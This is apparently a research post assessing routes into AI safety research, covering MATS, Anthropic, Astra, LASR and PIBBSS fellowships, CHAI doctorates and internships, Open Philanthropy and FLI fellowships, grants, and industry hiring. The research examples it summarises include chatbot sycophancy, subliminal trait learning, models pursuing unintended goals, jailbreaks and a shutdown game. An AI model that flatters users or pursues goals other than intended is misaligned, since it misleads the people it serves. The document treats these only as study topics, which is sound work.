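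The 80% is also higher than expected from the 2024 survey. If it applied to the 157 alumni of the first four rounds, about 82% of those who didn't reply would have to be in the field, a slightly higher share than among those who did. The difference could be because more alumni found jobs after the survey, or because "safety or security" covers more work than alignment. MATS has not explained how it calculated the 80%.

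*Impact Analyst* (2026), a MATS job advertisement from September, describes the organisation's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be", even though MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards research. The analyst will build a reliable record of what fellows do after the programme and estimate how much an additional fellow or mentor adds. The 2024 survey still seems to be the fullest account of its alumni that MATS has published.

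### How many fellows attend several programmes

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay tried to track 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships through their LinkedIn profiles. About a third of the profiles came from programmes that train people for policy work or journalism, so his overall figures don't describe alignment researchers alone.

He found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. The table lists the programmes in his data that train technical researchers, some of which also take people working on governance.

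| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15%) | 15 (7%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (10%) | 17 (20%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (12%) | 10 (15%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (12%) | 9 (17%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16%) | 3 (10%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12%) | 72 (11%) |

People who attend more than one programme tend to do MATS late, and more often do ERA before another programme. On the technical side, the strongest links were between MATS and three of the programmes in the last section. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. On the governance side, 13 had gone directly between ERA and GovAI, a fellowship in AI policy research, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos.

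These numbers are small for programmes that say they aim partly to prepare people for fellowships. Even if all 29 technical links were people moving into MATS, they would make up only 13% of its profiles. The true share is probably higher because, as Clay points out, people may leave a part-time course off LinkedIn once they have something more impressive to list. But unless most people who took these courses leave them off, most MATS fellows did not come through these three programmes.

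Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. One reader disagreed, and suggested that some people need six months of funding and mentorship instead of three. A second fellowship could also mean that someone couldn't find a job. The profiles don't show which explanation is right. They do suggest that adding up the programmes' alumni lists would count some people more than once and overstate the number trained, but probably by well under half.

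Clay also estimated that around 80% of the people in his data still worked in AI safety. He described this as a rough indication. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high.

Clay's sample is another reason for doubt. He thinks it covers at most about half of all alumni, because he could find only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. If it covers exactly half, and 80% of that half work in the field, the share of all alumni in the field could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. People who have left for other careers have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship, so the true figure is probably below 80%. MATS's survey has much the same weakness, so the fact that both came out at about 80% is only weak confirmation.

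In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that around 30 of the fellows (4.5%) worked at frontier labs but not on safety teams. Not all of them will have been working on capabilities, since labs also employ people in policy, operations and security. Like MATS's survey, this suggests that few fellows go into capabilities work.

### How other fellowships compare

The other main technical fellowships are designed differently. Anthropic's fellows choose from projects that its researchers propose, and work on them full time for four months. LASR Labs, in London, lasts 13 weeks. Participants assess possible projects in the first week, then form teams of three or four and spend 12 weeks writing a paper with a supervisor. Astra, a five-month programme in Berkeley run by Constellation, has one stream for machine-learning research and another for strategy and governance. PIBBSS, since renamed Principles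 of Intelligence, looks for researchers in fields such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology, and gives them three months with a mentor from AI safety. Most of them have a doctorate or are working on one.

Anthropic reports that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time to work on AI safety, and that many others went to work on safety elsewhere, though it gives no number for the latter. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. If only 120 of them had finished when Anthropic calculated this figure, at least 42 would have joined, more than the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted at the company in September 2025. The fellowship has evidently become one of Anthropic's main ways of recruiting safety researchers.

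According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, more than 80% of its first cohort now work full time in AI safety, but that cohort has had the longest to find work, and Constellation doesn't give a figure for later ones. Astra has also led to jobs with the hosts. Michael Chen worked with METR during the programme and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt's mentor was Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, where Bhatt now runs a team. A fellowship that leads to a job with the host works partly as a long job interview. Five months of working together gives an employer much better evidence than a few interviews, so these fellowships may improve hiring even when they teach fellows little.

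LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It gave the same figure in its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme and in an earlier one, although new cohorts had finished in between. The share may have stayed at about 90%, or LASR Labs may not have recalculated it. Its list of employers includes the EU's AI Act office and the funder Coefficient Giving, so some of these alumni aren't doing technical research.

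PIBBSS gives no job placement rate, but it says that more than 73 alumni have gone on to government, AI safety labs, academia or independent research. Most fellows were already academics, so they could count toward that total by returning to their old jobs.

PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship describes what each of the 12 fellows worked on, including the less successful projects. Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to interpretability and studied which features of a language model tend to be active together. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on mathematics that researchers use to study how models develop during training. One fellow was offered a postdoctoral post as a direct result of the programme, and another was a journalist preparing to write about AI. Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them 7 out of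 10 or higher. An outsider could look up the 12 fellows and check what they have done since.

The table sets out what each programme reports.

| Programme | Jobs | Papers | Organisations founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% of alumni in the field | More than 220 from 631 participants | About 10% of pre-2025 alumni co-founded a start-up |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic | More than 65% of fellows published | No figure |
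| Astra | More than 80% of the first cohort in full-time safety roles | No figure | AI Futures Project |
| LASR Labs | 90% of previous cohorts in safety or security | One per team; half of those from spring 2025 accepted at NeurIPS | No figure |
| PIBBSS | No rate | Individual projects listed | Simplex |

None of the columns can be used to rank the programmes. Anthropic's 35% covers one employer, so it isn't comparable with LASR's 90%, which covers the whole field. Astra's figure leaves out recent fellows, while MATS's apparently includes them. The programmes also choose from different applicants. Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of applicants, and PIBBSS picks people who already have research training, so their alumni would probably differ even if the programmes were identical.

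The publication figures aren't directly comparable either, because some count papers and others count people who have published. MATS has produced about 0.35 papers per participant, and LASR produces about 0.25 to 0.33, or one for every three or four people. Anthropic reports the share of its fellows who have published. LASR should score close to 100% on that measure, because everyone on a team can be an author of its paper, so it could rank first or last depending on which measure is used.

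LASR seems to have improved between 2024 and spring 2025. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of its 2024 papers, while the main NeurIPS conference, which is much harder to get into, accepted half of its spring 2025 papers. The improvement may have come from stronger applicants or better supervisors rather than better training.

Anthropic's reported publication rate, by contrast, has fallen. When it launched the programme, Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows and wanted each to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end. More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, compared with more than 65% of all fellows so far. The decline may not be real, because Anthropic has shortened the programme from six months to four and some recent fellows may not have had time to publish.

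### How much of the research is the fellows' own

Some of this research is clearly important. Nina Panickssery, a MATS fellow in summer 2023, wrote a paper on steering a language model by changing its internal activity as it runs. The paper won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and she then joined Anthropic and became a mentor. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to block a class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The company says this became a key part of the safeguards on its models. Other Anthropic fellows discovered "subliminal learning", in which one model acquires another's traits by training on data that seem unrelated to those traits. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for owls develops the same preference.

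Anthropic's mentors propose the fellows' projects, and the company gives each fellow about $15,000 of computing a month. A good paper may therefore show that the mentor had a good idea and found someone able to carry it out. The fellowship is still useful in that case, since the mentor might not have had time to do the project otherwise. But the paper is weaker evidence that the fellow has become an independent researcher. Later papers written without the mentor would be a better test of that.

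Co-authorship also makes the totals harder to interpret. MATS features *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper on why chatbots tell people what they want to hear, but lists only one of its 19 authors, Meg Tong, as a fellow. MATS now reports more than 19,000 citations for its fellows' work. If that total includes every citation of papers like this one, much of it is for work by other people. Dividing the credit equally among authors would give MATS one-nineteenth of this paper, which could be too little if Tong did much of the research. MATS also says that its fellows helped develop a dozen research agendas, including several that their mentors or other groups were pursuing at the same time.

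### What a fellowship costs

A MATS fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and up to $24,000 of computing over 12 weeks, for a total of up to $39,000 before housing, meals, offices and staff. Astra provides each fellow in its technical stream with $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month of computing, or roughly $117,000 over five months. An Anthropic fellow receives $3,850 a week and $15,000 a month of computing, or about $127,000 over four months.

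Arb estimated that AI Safety Camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each person who would not otherwise have become a researcher. MATS would spend more than that per additional researcher even if all its fellows would otherwise have left the field, which is very unlikely given how many already have research experience. So if Arb is roughly right, adding people to the field can't be the main justification for a fellowship. The research that fellows do during the programme has to be worth a large part of the money, or the fellowship has to make their later work much better or let them start it much sooner.

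MATS may be able to reduce its costs somewhat, since 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. But cutting stipends would tend to exclude those who needed the money, who may include people with the fewest other ways into the field.

### Organisations that alumni founded

A single successful organisation could justify the cost of many fellowships, because it can employ researchers for years. According to MATS, its alumni's start-ups include Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs, and a fellow from its summer 2024 round co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

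Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has said that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people with similar research interests whom one also likes working with. He said MATS let him see what others were working on and how well they did it before he committed to anything. Jesse Hoogland, the director of Timaeus, became interested at MATS in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences on the subject, which led to a new research agenda. These accounts fit with alumni's high ratings of their peers, and suggest that gathering capable people in one office may matter as much as the mentoring.

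Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo at Astra, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop. The three then founded the AI Futures Project. It produces forecasts rather than technical alignment research, so someone interested only in technical research would leave it out.

Several of these organisations appear in more than one programme's record, so a funder who added up the programmes' lists would count some of them twice. PIBBSS cites Simplex as a success of its own alumni, and AI Safety Camp lists Hobbhahn among its former participants. None of the programmes seems to have published how many researchers its alumni's organisations employ, or what those researchers have produced. Both would be fairly easy to collect and much more informative than the share of alumni who have founded something.

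## What have university labs and grants to individuals produced?

University labs keep researchers for years rather than the months of a fellowship, and several of the labs' former students now run AI safety organisations. The labs' records are less complete than the fellowships'. The fullest public list comes from CHAI, the Berkeley centre, and eight of the 15 former doctoral students on it have jobs that are clearly in AI safety. Among grants for independent research, 11 of 23 were judged successful in the main public follow-up, but some of those grants paid for other kinds of work. Neither source has a reliable count of people who left the field.

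### What a doctorate provides

A doctoral student gets a supervisor for several years, time to write a series of papers, and a degree that universities nearly always require of their professors. The main drawback is how long a doctorate takes. CHAI's *Our People* gives start and end dates for 13 former doctoral students, who took between four and seven years, with a median of five. A MATS fellowship with the longest extension lasts about 15 months.

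The extra time in a doctorate lets students change subject. Rohin Shah began his at Berkeley in 2014, working on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs automatically). He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, and now works on safety at Google DeepMind. Ethan Perez chose machine learning because 80,000 Hours suggested it could do a lot of good. He moved towards safety only during his doctorate at New York University, particularly after reading a paper on using debates between AI systems to oversee them. Alex Turner also turned to safety during his doctorate.

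Doctorates are common in the field but far from universal. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 20% of respondents had one, 40% had a master's as their highest degree and 40% a bachelor's. Of the eleven researchers in *How to become an AI safety researcher*, three had left a doctoral programme, and almost all the others had finished one or were still in one. The two sources are compatible because the survey counted only completed degrees, and some respondents were still studying for theirs.

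### CHAI's doctoral students

The table sorts CHAI's 15 listed alumni by the jobs and research it describes.

| Current work | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|
| Safety research, or running an organisation that does it | Adam Gleave (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) |
| Supporting safety researchers | Daniel Filan (MATS), Vael Gates (FAR AI) |
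| Professors who work on safe robotics | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
| Other or unclear | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |

Eight of 15 is 53%, well below the 75–90% that the main fellowships report. But CHAI's list isn't limited to successes, since it includes people who went to a self-driving car company and to Meta. Some people in the last row may also do safety work that their job titles don't show.

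The list is also incomplete. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, names four people who finished doctorates at CHAI in the year to spring 2023. Two of them are missing from the alumni section, including Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Scott Emmons, who also took his doctorate at CHAI and is now at Google DeepMind, is listed as an affiliate rather than an alumnus. Johannes Treutlein is still listed as a first-year student, although he moved to Anthropic long ago. If CHAI doesn't update the entries of students who leave, nobody can tell from the list how many dropped out.

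CHAI doesn't deserve all the credit for these careers. It opened in August 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, and at least five of the 15 had started their doctorates before then. Hendrycks's advisers were Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, Berkeley professors whom CHAI counts as affiliates, so Steinhardt's group deserves at least as much credit for his career as CHAI does.

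Some of the students' research became well known. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and his advisers described a game in which a robot tries to help a person without knowing exactly what that person wants, and has to learn it by cooperating with them. A year later they used a similar model to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to allow it, because it can learn something about the plan from the person's decision. Gleave showed that an AI player can make its opponent fail by behaving in ways that look random. He and ten co-authors, including Dennis, later used a related method to beat Go programs that play better than any human.

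Russell reports that CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers in the year from May 2022. That count may be slightly too high, because his publication list includes the Go paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. The centre probably had 20 to 25 doctoral students then, which gives 1.3 to 1.6 papers each. MATS produced 0.35 papers per participant in a programme of 10 to 12 weeks, which is a similar yearly rate, although it would be lower if it included the extra months that many fellows spend on extensions. These figures are too rough to show which route produces more papers per year, but they don't suggest a large difference.

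### Other groups

Public information about other labs' students mainly covers those who won fellowships. Besides Hendrycks, Steinhardt's award-winning students include Frances Ding, who studied how to make machine learning reliable and fair, and Meena Jagadeesan, who studied the incentives that automated decisions create. Neither topic is strictly alignment, although both could be relevant to it.

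David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, supervised Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar at Cambridge. Langosco has studied AI systems that competently pursue a different goal from the one they were trained on. Anwar helped write a long review of the limitations of RLHF. Both won fellowships in 2022, but the fellowship records don't cover their later work. The records also omit students without such an award, so they identify only some of the alignment researchers a supervisor may have trained, and can't be used to calculate what share of the group became alignment researchers.

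### CHAI's internships

CHAI also takes interns for a few months. It lists more than 50 former interns, far more than its doctoral graduates. Each intern works on a research project with a mentor, often a doctoral student. An advertisement for the 2026 round, *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, says that most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author.

The 2021 cohort is the easiest to follow, because CHAI (2021) published the names when it welcomed 16 interns and collaborators, its largest group until then. At least five of the 13 interns went further in the field:

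- Neel Nanda is now at Google DeepMind.
- Erik Jenner and Michelle Li returned to CHAI for doctorates, Li after two years at the self-driving car company Waymo.
- Langosco went to Krueger's group.
- Yawen Duan began a doctorate at Cambridge with a fellowship for AI safety.

That makes 38% a minimum. The true share could be much higher, because most of CHAI's entries for former interns describe what they were doing when they interned. Turner, for example, has one entry as a fourth-year doctoral student and another as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

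The projects can also take a long time to produce published work. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, another 2021 intern, worked with Gleave and a collaborator on how much an AI system can learn about someone's goals from different kinds of data. Their paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, two years later.

CHAI uses its internship partly to find doctoral students. Treutlein, Julian Yocum, Jenner and Li were all interns before they began doctorates there. As with fellowships that lead to a job with the host, a good internship may mainly help the lab choose the right people. It also tends to attract people who have already started in the field. Nanda, for example, had worked with DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute before his internship.

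### Doctoral fellowships

Some funders pay for the student instead of the lab. Between 2018 and 2022, Open Philanthropy named 41 Open Phil AI Fellows at a cost of about $9 million, or $220,000 each. In 2021, the fellowship paid tuition and a stipend of $40,000 a year for up to five years (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*).

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* has a short biography of each fellow, written at the time of the award. The last column of the table counts the fellows whose biography describes work on getting AI systems to learn or pursue the right goals. This count takes some judgement, and another reader might classify one or two people differently.

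| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Describing alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | 0 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | 1 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | 2 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 2 |
| 2022 | Not given | 11 | 8 |

(For 2021, Open Philanthropy gives a total of four fellows but describes five. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides its money, gives five.)

Only three of Open Philanthropy's first 25 fellows described alignment work. The others included Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks to trillions of parameters. Critics expected excellent researchers in unrelated areas to take the money and continue their existing work. Catherine, a member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff, wrote that the fellows were mostly not "early-career 'AI safety' researchers".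 Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to build a community of strong researchers who cared about AI's long-term effects and would decide for themselves what to work on.

Whether that worked depends on what the fellows did afterwards, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a follow-up. Perez's case supports its approach, since he was a fellow in 2020 and his biography from that year doesn't mention safety. CHAI's list gives later jobs for three others. Hendrycks and Gleave lead AI safety organisations, and Milli studies the social effects of AI at Meta. But these three are easy to trace because they belonged to an AI safety lab, so they are probably not typical of the 41 fellows.

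The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has a stricter test and funds doctoral students only for work on "AI existential safety", which means understanding and preventing permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 fellows since 2022. The institute funded five of them jointly with Open Philanthropy, so the two programmes supported 51 different people. At least six of the 15 had been CHAI interns.

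The institute reports a later job for only one fellow, Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at Toronto. Eleven of the 15 papers it lists come from her lab. Ten fellows have no papers listed, but at least three of them, Jenner, Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld, appear as authors in Russell's report.

Fellows must also promise to donate half their pay if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. The Future of Life Institute considers such moves harmful because these companies are racing to build very advanced AI and don't push for strong regulation. Five of CHAI's 15 listed alumni work at companies named in the pledge. The institute would count the safety researchers among them as losses, though most fellowships would report them as successes. The institute has paused the programme to reconsider it and is taking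 no applications in autumn 2026.

### Grants to independent researchers

A grant to an individual pays for research time but usually comes without a supervisor or colleagues. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist, became interested in the nature of agency and left his job at a start-up in 2018. After MIRI's summer fellowship, he got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to study abstraction. The fund's April 2019 round also paid for independent work to clarify the field's basic concepts. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, the fund left it to researchers at MIRI to judge the quality of one grantee's results.

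In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) followed up on the grants from this round and the one before it, at least two years after they were awarded. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared what he found with what he thought the grant should have achieved. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Rating | Grants | Money |
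|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 (13%) | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 |

By Sempere's standard, 48% of the grants succeeded, or up to 74% if all the grants he found little information about also succeeded. He describes the success rate as 30–40%, which is lower than his table implies. He first suspected that grantees he could find little about had failed, but he later found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

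These ratings are weak evidence of how many alignment researchers the fund produced. Sempere published only two of his assessments, because he didn't want to embarrass people who had taken a reasonable risk. One was of Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, and the other of a community centre in Moscow. Both counted as successes, but neither grant was for research. A grant could also meet expectations only because they were low.

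Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. Sempere suggests that people often do something unpaid, show they are good at it, and get funding later. If so, many successful grantees were already researchers before the fund paid them, and the grants mainly let them do more.

The fund has changed since then, so Sempere's results may not apply to later grants. In a round at the end of 2021, it gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees and accepted 54% of the applications that passed an initial screening (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *Long-Term Future Fund*). Two grantees asked to be left out of the public report, so an outsider who repeated Sempere's exercise would miss some people, and those who expect to fail may be the most likely to ask for privacy.

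### Is a doctorate still worth the time?

Someone who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 and took the median five years would finish in 2031. Anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful before then has a reason to skip the degree and start work now. One MATS alumnus paused a doctorate to join an Anthropic team that deliberately trains models with dangerous flaws to study them. The alumnus hoped to contribute directly to safety decisions and to gain engineering experience with the most advanced models. University students rarely have the same resources. The Future of Life Institute gives each fellow a $10,000 fund for travel and computing, while an Anthropic fellow gets about $15,000 of computing every month.

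Doctoral students begin research well before they finish a five-year degree. Hadfield-Menell published his best-known papers three or four years into his doctorate, and Gleave did his work on adversarial players before he graduated. Students can also leave early. Chan worked at Redwood Research and then METR while still enrolled at Berkeley. Doctoral students are cheap to fund, too. An Open Phil AI Fellow cost $220,000, less than two of Anthropic's four-month fellowships.

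Professors can also train other researchers. Hadfield-Menell advised Yocum at MIT before Yocum went to Berkeley for his doctorate. But this benefit is the slowest to arrive. If a student graduated in 2031 and immediately became a professor, their first doctoral students would finish in about 2036. Training researchers is therefore a good reason to take a doctorate only for someone who thinks the field will still need new ones by then.

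Whether to do a doctorate also depends on the alternative. Someone offered a full-time alignment job under a good mentor would gain little from a doctorate except the degree and more freedom to choose topics. Someone who would otherwise live on short grants might gain a lot, since a doctorate can provide five years of funding and supervision. That holds only if the supervisor allows work on alignment. One MATS alumnus worked on other topics as a postdoctoral researcher and thought about alignment in their spare time.

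Nobody seems to have compared similar people who did and didn't do a doctorate, so these arguments rest on individual cases and on guesses about how fast AI will advance. CHAI could provide some evidence by recording what happened to everyone who started a doctorate or an internship there, including those who left. There have been a few dozen doctoral students and perhaps a hundred interns over ten years, so this would probably take one person a week or two.

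## What has recruitment from industry produced?

Lab employees did much of the best-known early alignment work, and entered the field before most of today's fellowships existed. Anthropic built its early technical staff mainly from physicists, software engineers and other people without a doctorate in machine learning. But none of the main employers seems to publish what its safety researchers did before they joined, so nobody knows what share of them came from industry, or how their work compares with that of former fellows.

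People who come to alignment from industry start from very different positions. Some were already doing machine-learning research at a lab and switched to alignment. Others were engineers or scientists whom a lab hired from other work. A third group is senior professionals, such as managers, lawyers and officials, who want to change career after a decade or more. Most of the evidence on this group concerns jobs other than research.

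### Researchers who turned to alignment inside a lab

Anthropic tells applicants that its research continues work its team did before the company existed. It lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, learning from human preferences (the basis of RLHF) and "circuits", an interpretability approach that traces how small groups of artificial neurons work together, among other work. *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016 and the main paper on human preferences in 2017, before the first AI Safety Camp and well before MATS. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, four at Google or OpenAI and two at universities.

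So today's fellowships didn't bring these researchers into the field, though books, friends or the small community around MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute may have influenced them.

Google DeepMind's safety team has existed since 2016. Rohin Shah (2025) writes in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that the company's founders were already interested in AI safety in 2010, when hardly anyone worked on it. The team has recruited by several routes. Ramana Kumar joined in its second round of hires, after a doctorate and a MIRI workshop, and Shah, who now leads the team, came through CHAI. Working on alignment at a company is therefore poor evidence that someone came from industry.

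Companies' safety papers attract far more citations than universities' do, but Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company labs and back. A company's well-cited paper may therefore be the work of someone trained at a university.

Shah also roughly compared the labs' output in 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of papers on the safety of very advanced AI, and OpenAI published fewer. Anthropic probably had a much larger safety team, which would mean Google DeepMind published more per person. Shah calls this a "very dumb baseline", since it ignores quality and unpublished work. He is also comparing his own team with its rivals.

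Some moves between companies add nobody to the field. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI, and safety-minded staff have continued to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures. These moves may make the researchers more productive, but counting each lab's new arrivals would overstate the field's growth. *Pathways to AGI* also argues that discoveries made elsewhere will have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models. That is probably too strong, because labs publish some of their safety research and competitors adopted RLHF. Still, a researcher inside a company can influence how it trains a particular model, which is hard to do from outside.

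### Lab residencies

A residency is a temporary paid job that lets a lab train and try out people from other fields. OpenAI announced one for researchers and engineers who were not yet working on AI, with the first cohort starting in April 2022. Residents would spend six months working on active projects with OpenAI's teams at full salary. The research track was for people with achievements in subjects such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

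OpenAI's residency replaced two earlier programmes, Scholars and Fellows, which had put more emphasis on a curriculum. In three years the company's mentorship programmes had produced more than 20 full-time hires, or one in six of its technical staff, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of those hires worked on alignment.

It quotes three former participants. Christine McLeavey managed the team working on models that handle text, images and sound, Christina Kim was a software engineer on applied AI, and Jonathan Ward was about to join the Alignment team. Ward said that having a mentor, computing infrastructure and colleagues had helped him acquire research taste. Safety fellowships try to provide much the same things. Three testimonials can't show what share of participants went into alignment, but they suggest that the programmes trained AI researchers in general, and that alignment was one of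 several fields they might enter.

OpenAI was still running the residency in 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) described the residency's six-figure salaries as a bargain, when some AI companies were offering individual researchers nine figures. A lab can therefore justify a residency as cheap recruitment even if no resident works on safety.

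Labs now also run programmes specifically for safety, such as Anthropic's fellowship. OpenAI's safety fellowship for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so it has no results yet (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's fellows don't need a doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, but so few applicants get in that most fellows probably far exceed the requirements. An engineer who left a software company for one of these programmes would appear in the figures as a fellowship success, despite having learned most of the skills in industry.

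### Engineers and scientists from other fields

In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones explained why Anthropic, where he worked, wanted programmers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was capable enough that it might already have some of the faults researchers feared in later systems. Researchers could now run experiments on a real model, but the experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

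Every engineer at Anthropic at the time had been a very good software engineer before joining AI safety. Jones suggested that people test themselves by asking whether they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. In a later comment, Jones estimated that someone who already knew the mathematics would need a few months of full-time study before machine learning stopped being the main obstacle to getting hired.

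These engineers did more than support the researchers. According to Jones, engineers were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* says that all of the company's papers have engineers as authors, often listed first. GPT-3 was an advance in capabilities, though, and Anthropic doesn't separate its alignment papers from the rest.

The most specific data on backgrounds come from the comments on *How to become an AI safety researcher*. Jones looked up Anthropic's technical staff when there were 24 of them, and another commenter used staff pages and LinkedIn to find the share of researchers at three nonprofits who had at least started a doctorate.

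| Employer | People covered | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early on | 24 technical staff | 12 had doctorates: 9 in physics, 2 in philosophy, 1 in biology |
| Anthropic, more recently | All technical staff | About half had no earlier machine-learning experience; about half have doctorates |
| Redwood Research | 8 research staff | 1 had started a doctorate |
| MIRI | 11 research staff | 5 had started a doctorate |
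| Alignment Research Center | Research staff | Half had started a doctorate |

None of the first 24 people at Anthropic had a doctorate in machine learning, although the company had hired two people with one by the time Jones wrote. This is good evidence that a doctorate in the subject wasn't necessary. But the physicists weren't necessarily new to AI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so some of the 24 must already have had several years of experience in the field.

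The nonprofit figures show that many researchers had never started a doctorate, but not whether they came from a software company, from a fellowship or straight from a first degree. William Saunders worked at Google before his summer fellowship and unfinished doctorate, but the figures would record only that he had started a doctorate.

Google DeepMind also hires engineers without a background in alignment. In 2025 Shah wrote that applicants needn't have read hundreds of papers and posts on the subject, and that research engineers didn't need a doctorate. He did expect applicants to understand the basic reasons for alignment research. The company's 2026 advertisement, *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind*, puts more emphasis on beliefs and motivation. It describes team members as people who think very advanced AI might come soon and could threaten humanity's survival, and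 it asks applicants without relevant jobs to explain why they want to change direction.

The engineering skills that labs look for have also changed since Jones wrote. Google DeepMind now lets applicants use AI coding agents in every engineering interview and expects most who choose not to use them to fail. Being able to write large amounts of reliable code by hand may have got someone hired in 2021, but it is probably worth less now.

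Lab staff also contribute to the fellowships' results. About ten members of Shah's team did substantial mentoring outside the company. Over a year, they supervised around 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. The team sometimes recommends MATS mentoring for projects that don't need a lab's resources. A fellowship may list the resulting papers as its own output, but it could not have offered those projects without mentors from industry.

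The British government built its technical team by hiring people who already had experience. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate to join. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, whose main performance measure was its staff's combined years of frontier AI experience, which reached 150 by November 2023 and 168 by January 2024. Nobody could have trained people to that level in a few months, so the staff must have gained nearly all of their experience in earlier jobs and at universities.

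The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical staff from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but doesn't say how many came from each. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, so for people like them, moving into government was not much of a career change.

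### Senior professionals who change career

People from outside AI seem to find the move much harder. An interview study published on the EA Forum in 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals and 7 people who led AI safety organisations or helped them recruit. Thirteen of the professionals, who had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, policy, law and consulting, described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

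Most of the professionals came to the study through an earlier article, in which the same team argued that AI safety lacked a clear way in for "generalists" (people who run operations, build organisations or manage research) and invited readers to share their experiences. Readers who had struggled were probably more likely to respond. The sample also mixed people who had found a job with people who were still looking. The study therefore helps identify the obstacles, but it can't show how many senior applicants fail, and it provides little evidence about people who want to do alignment research themselves.

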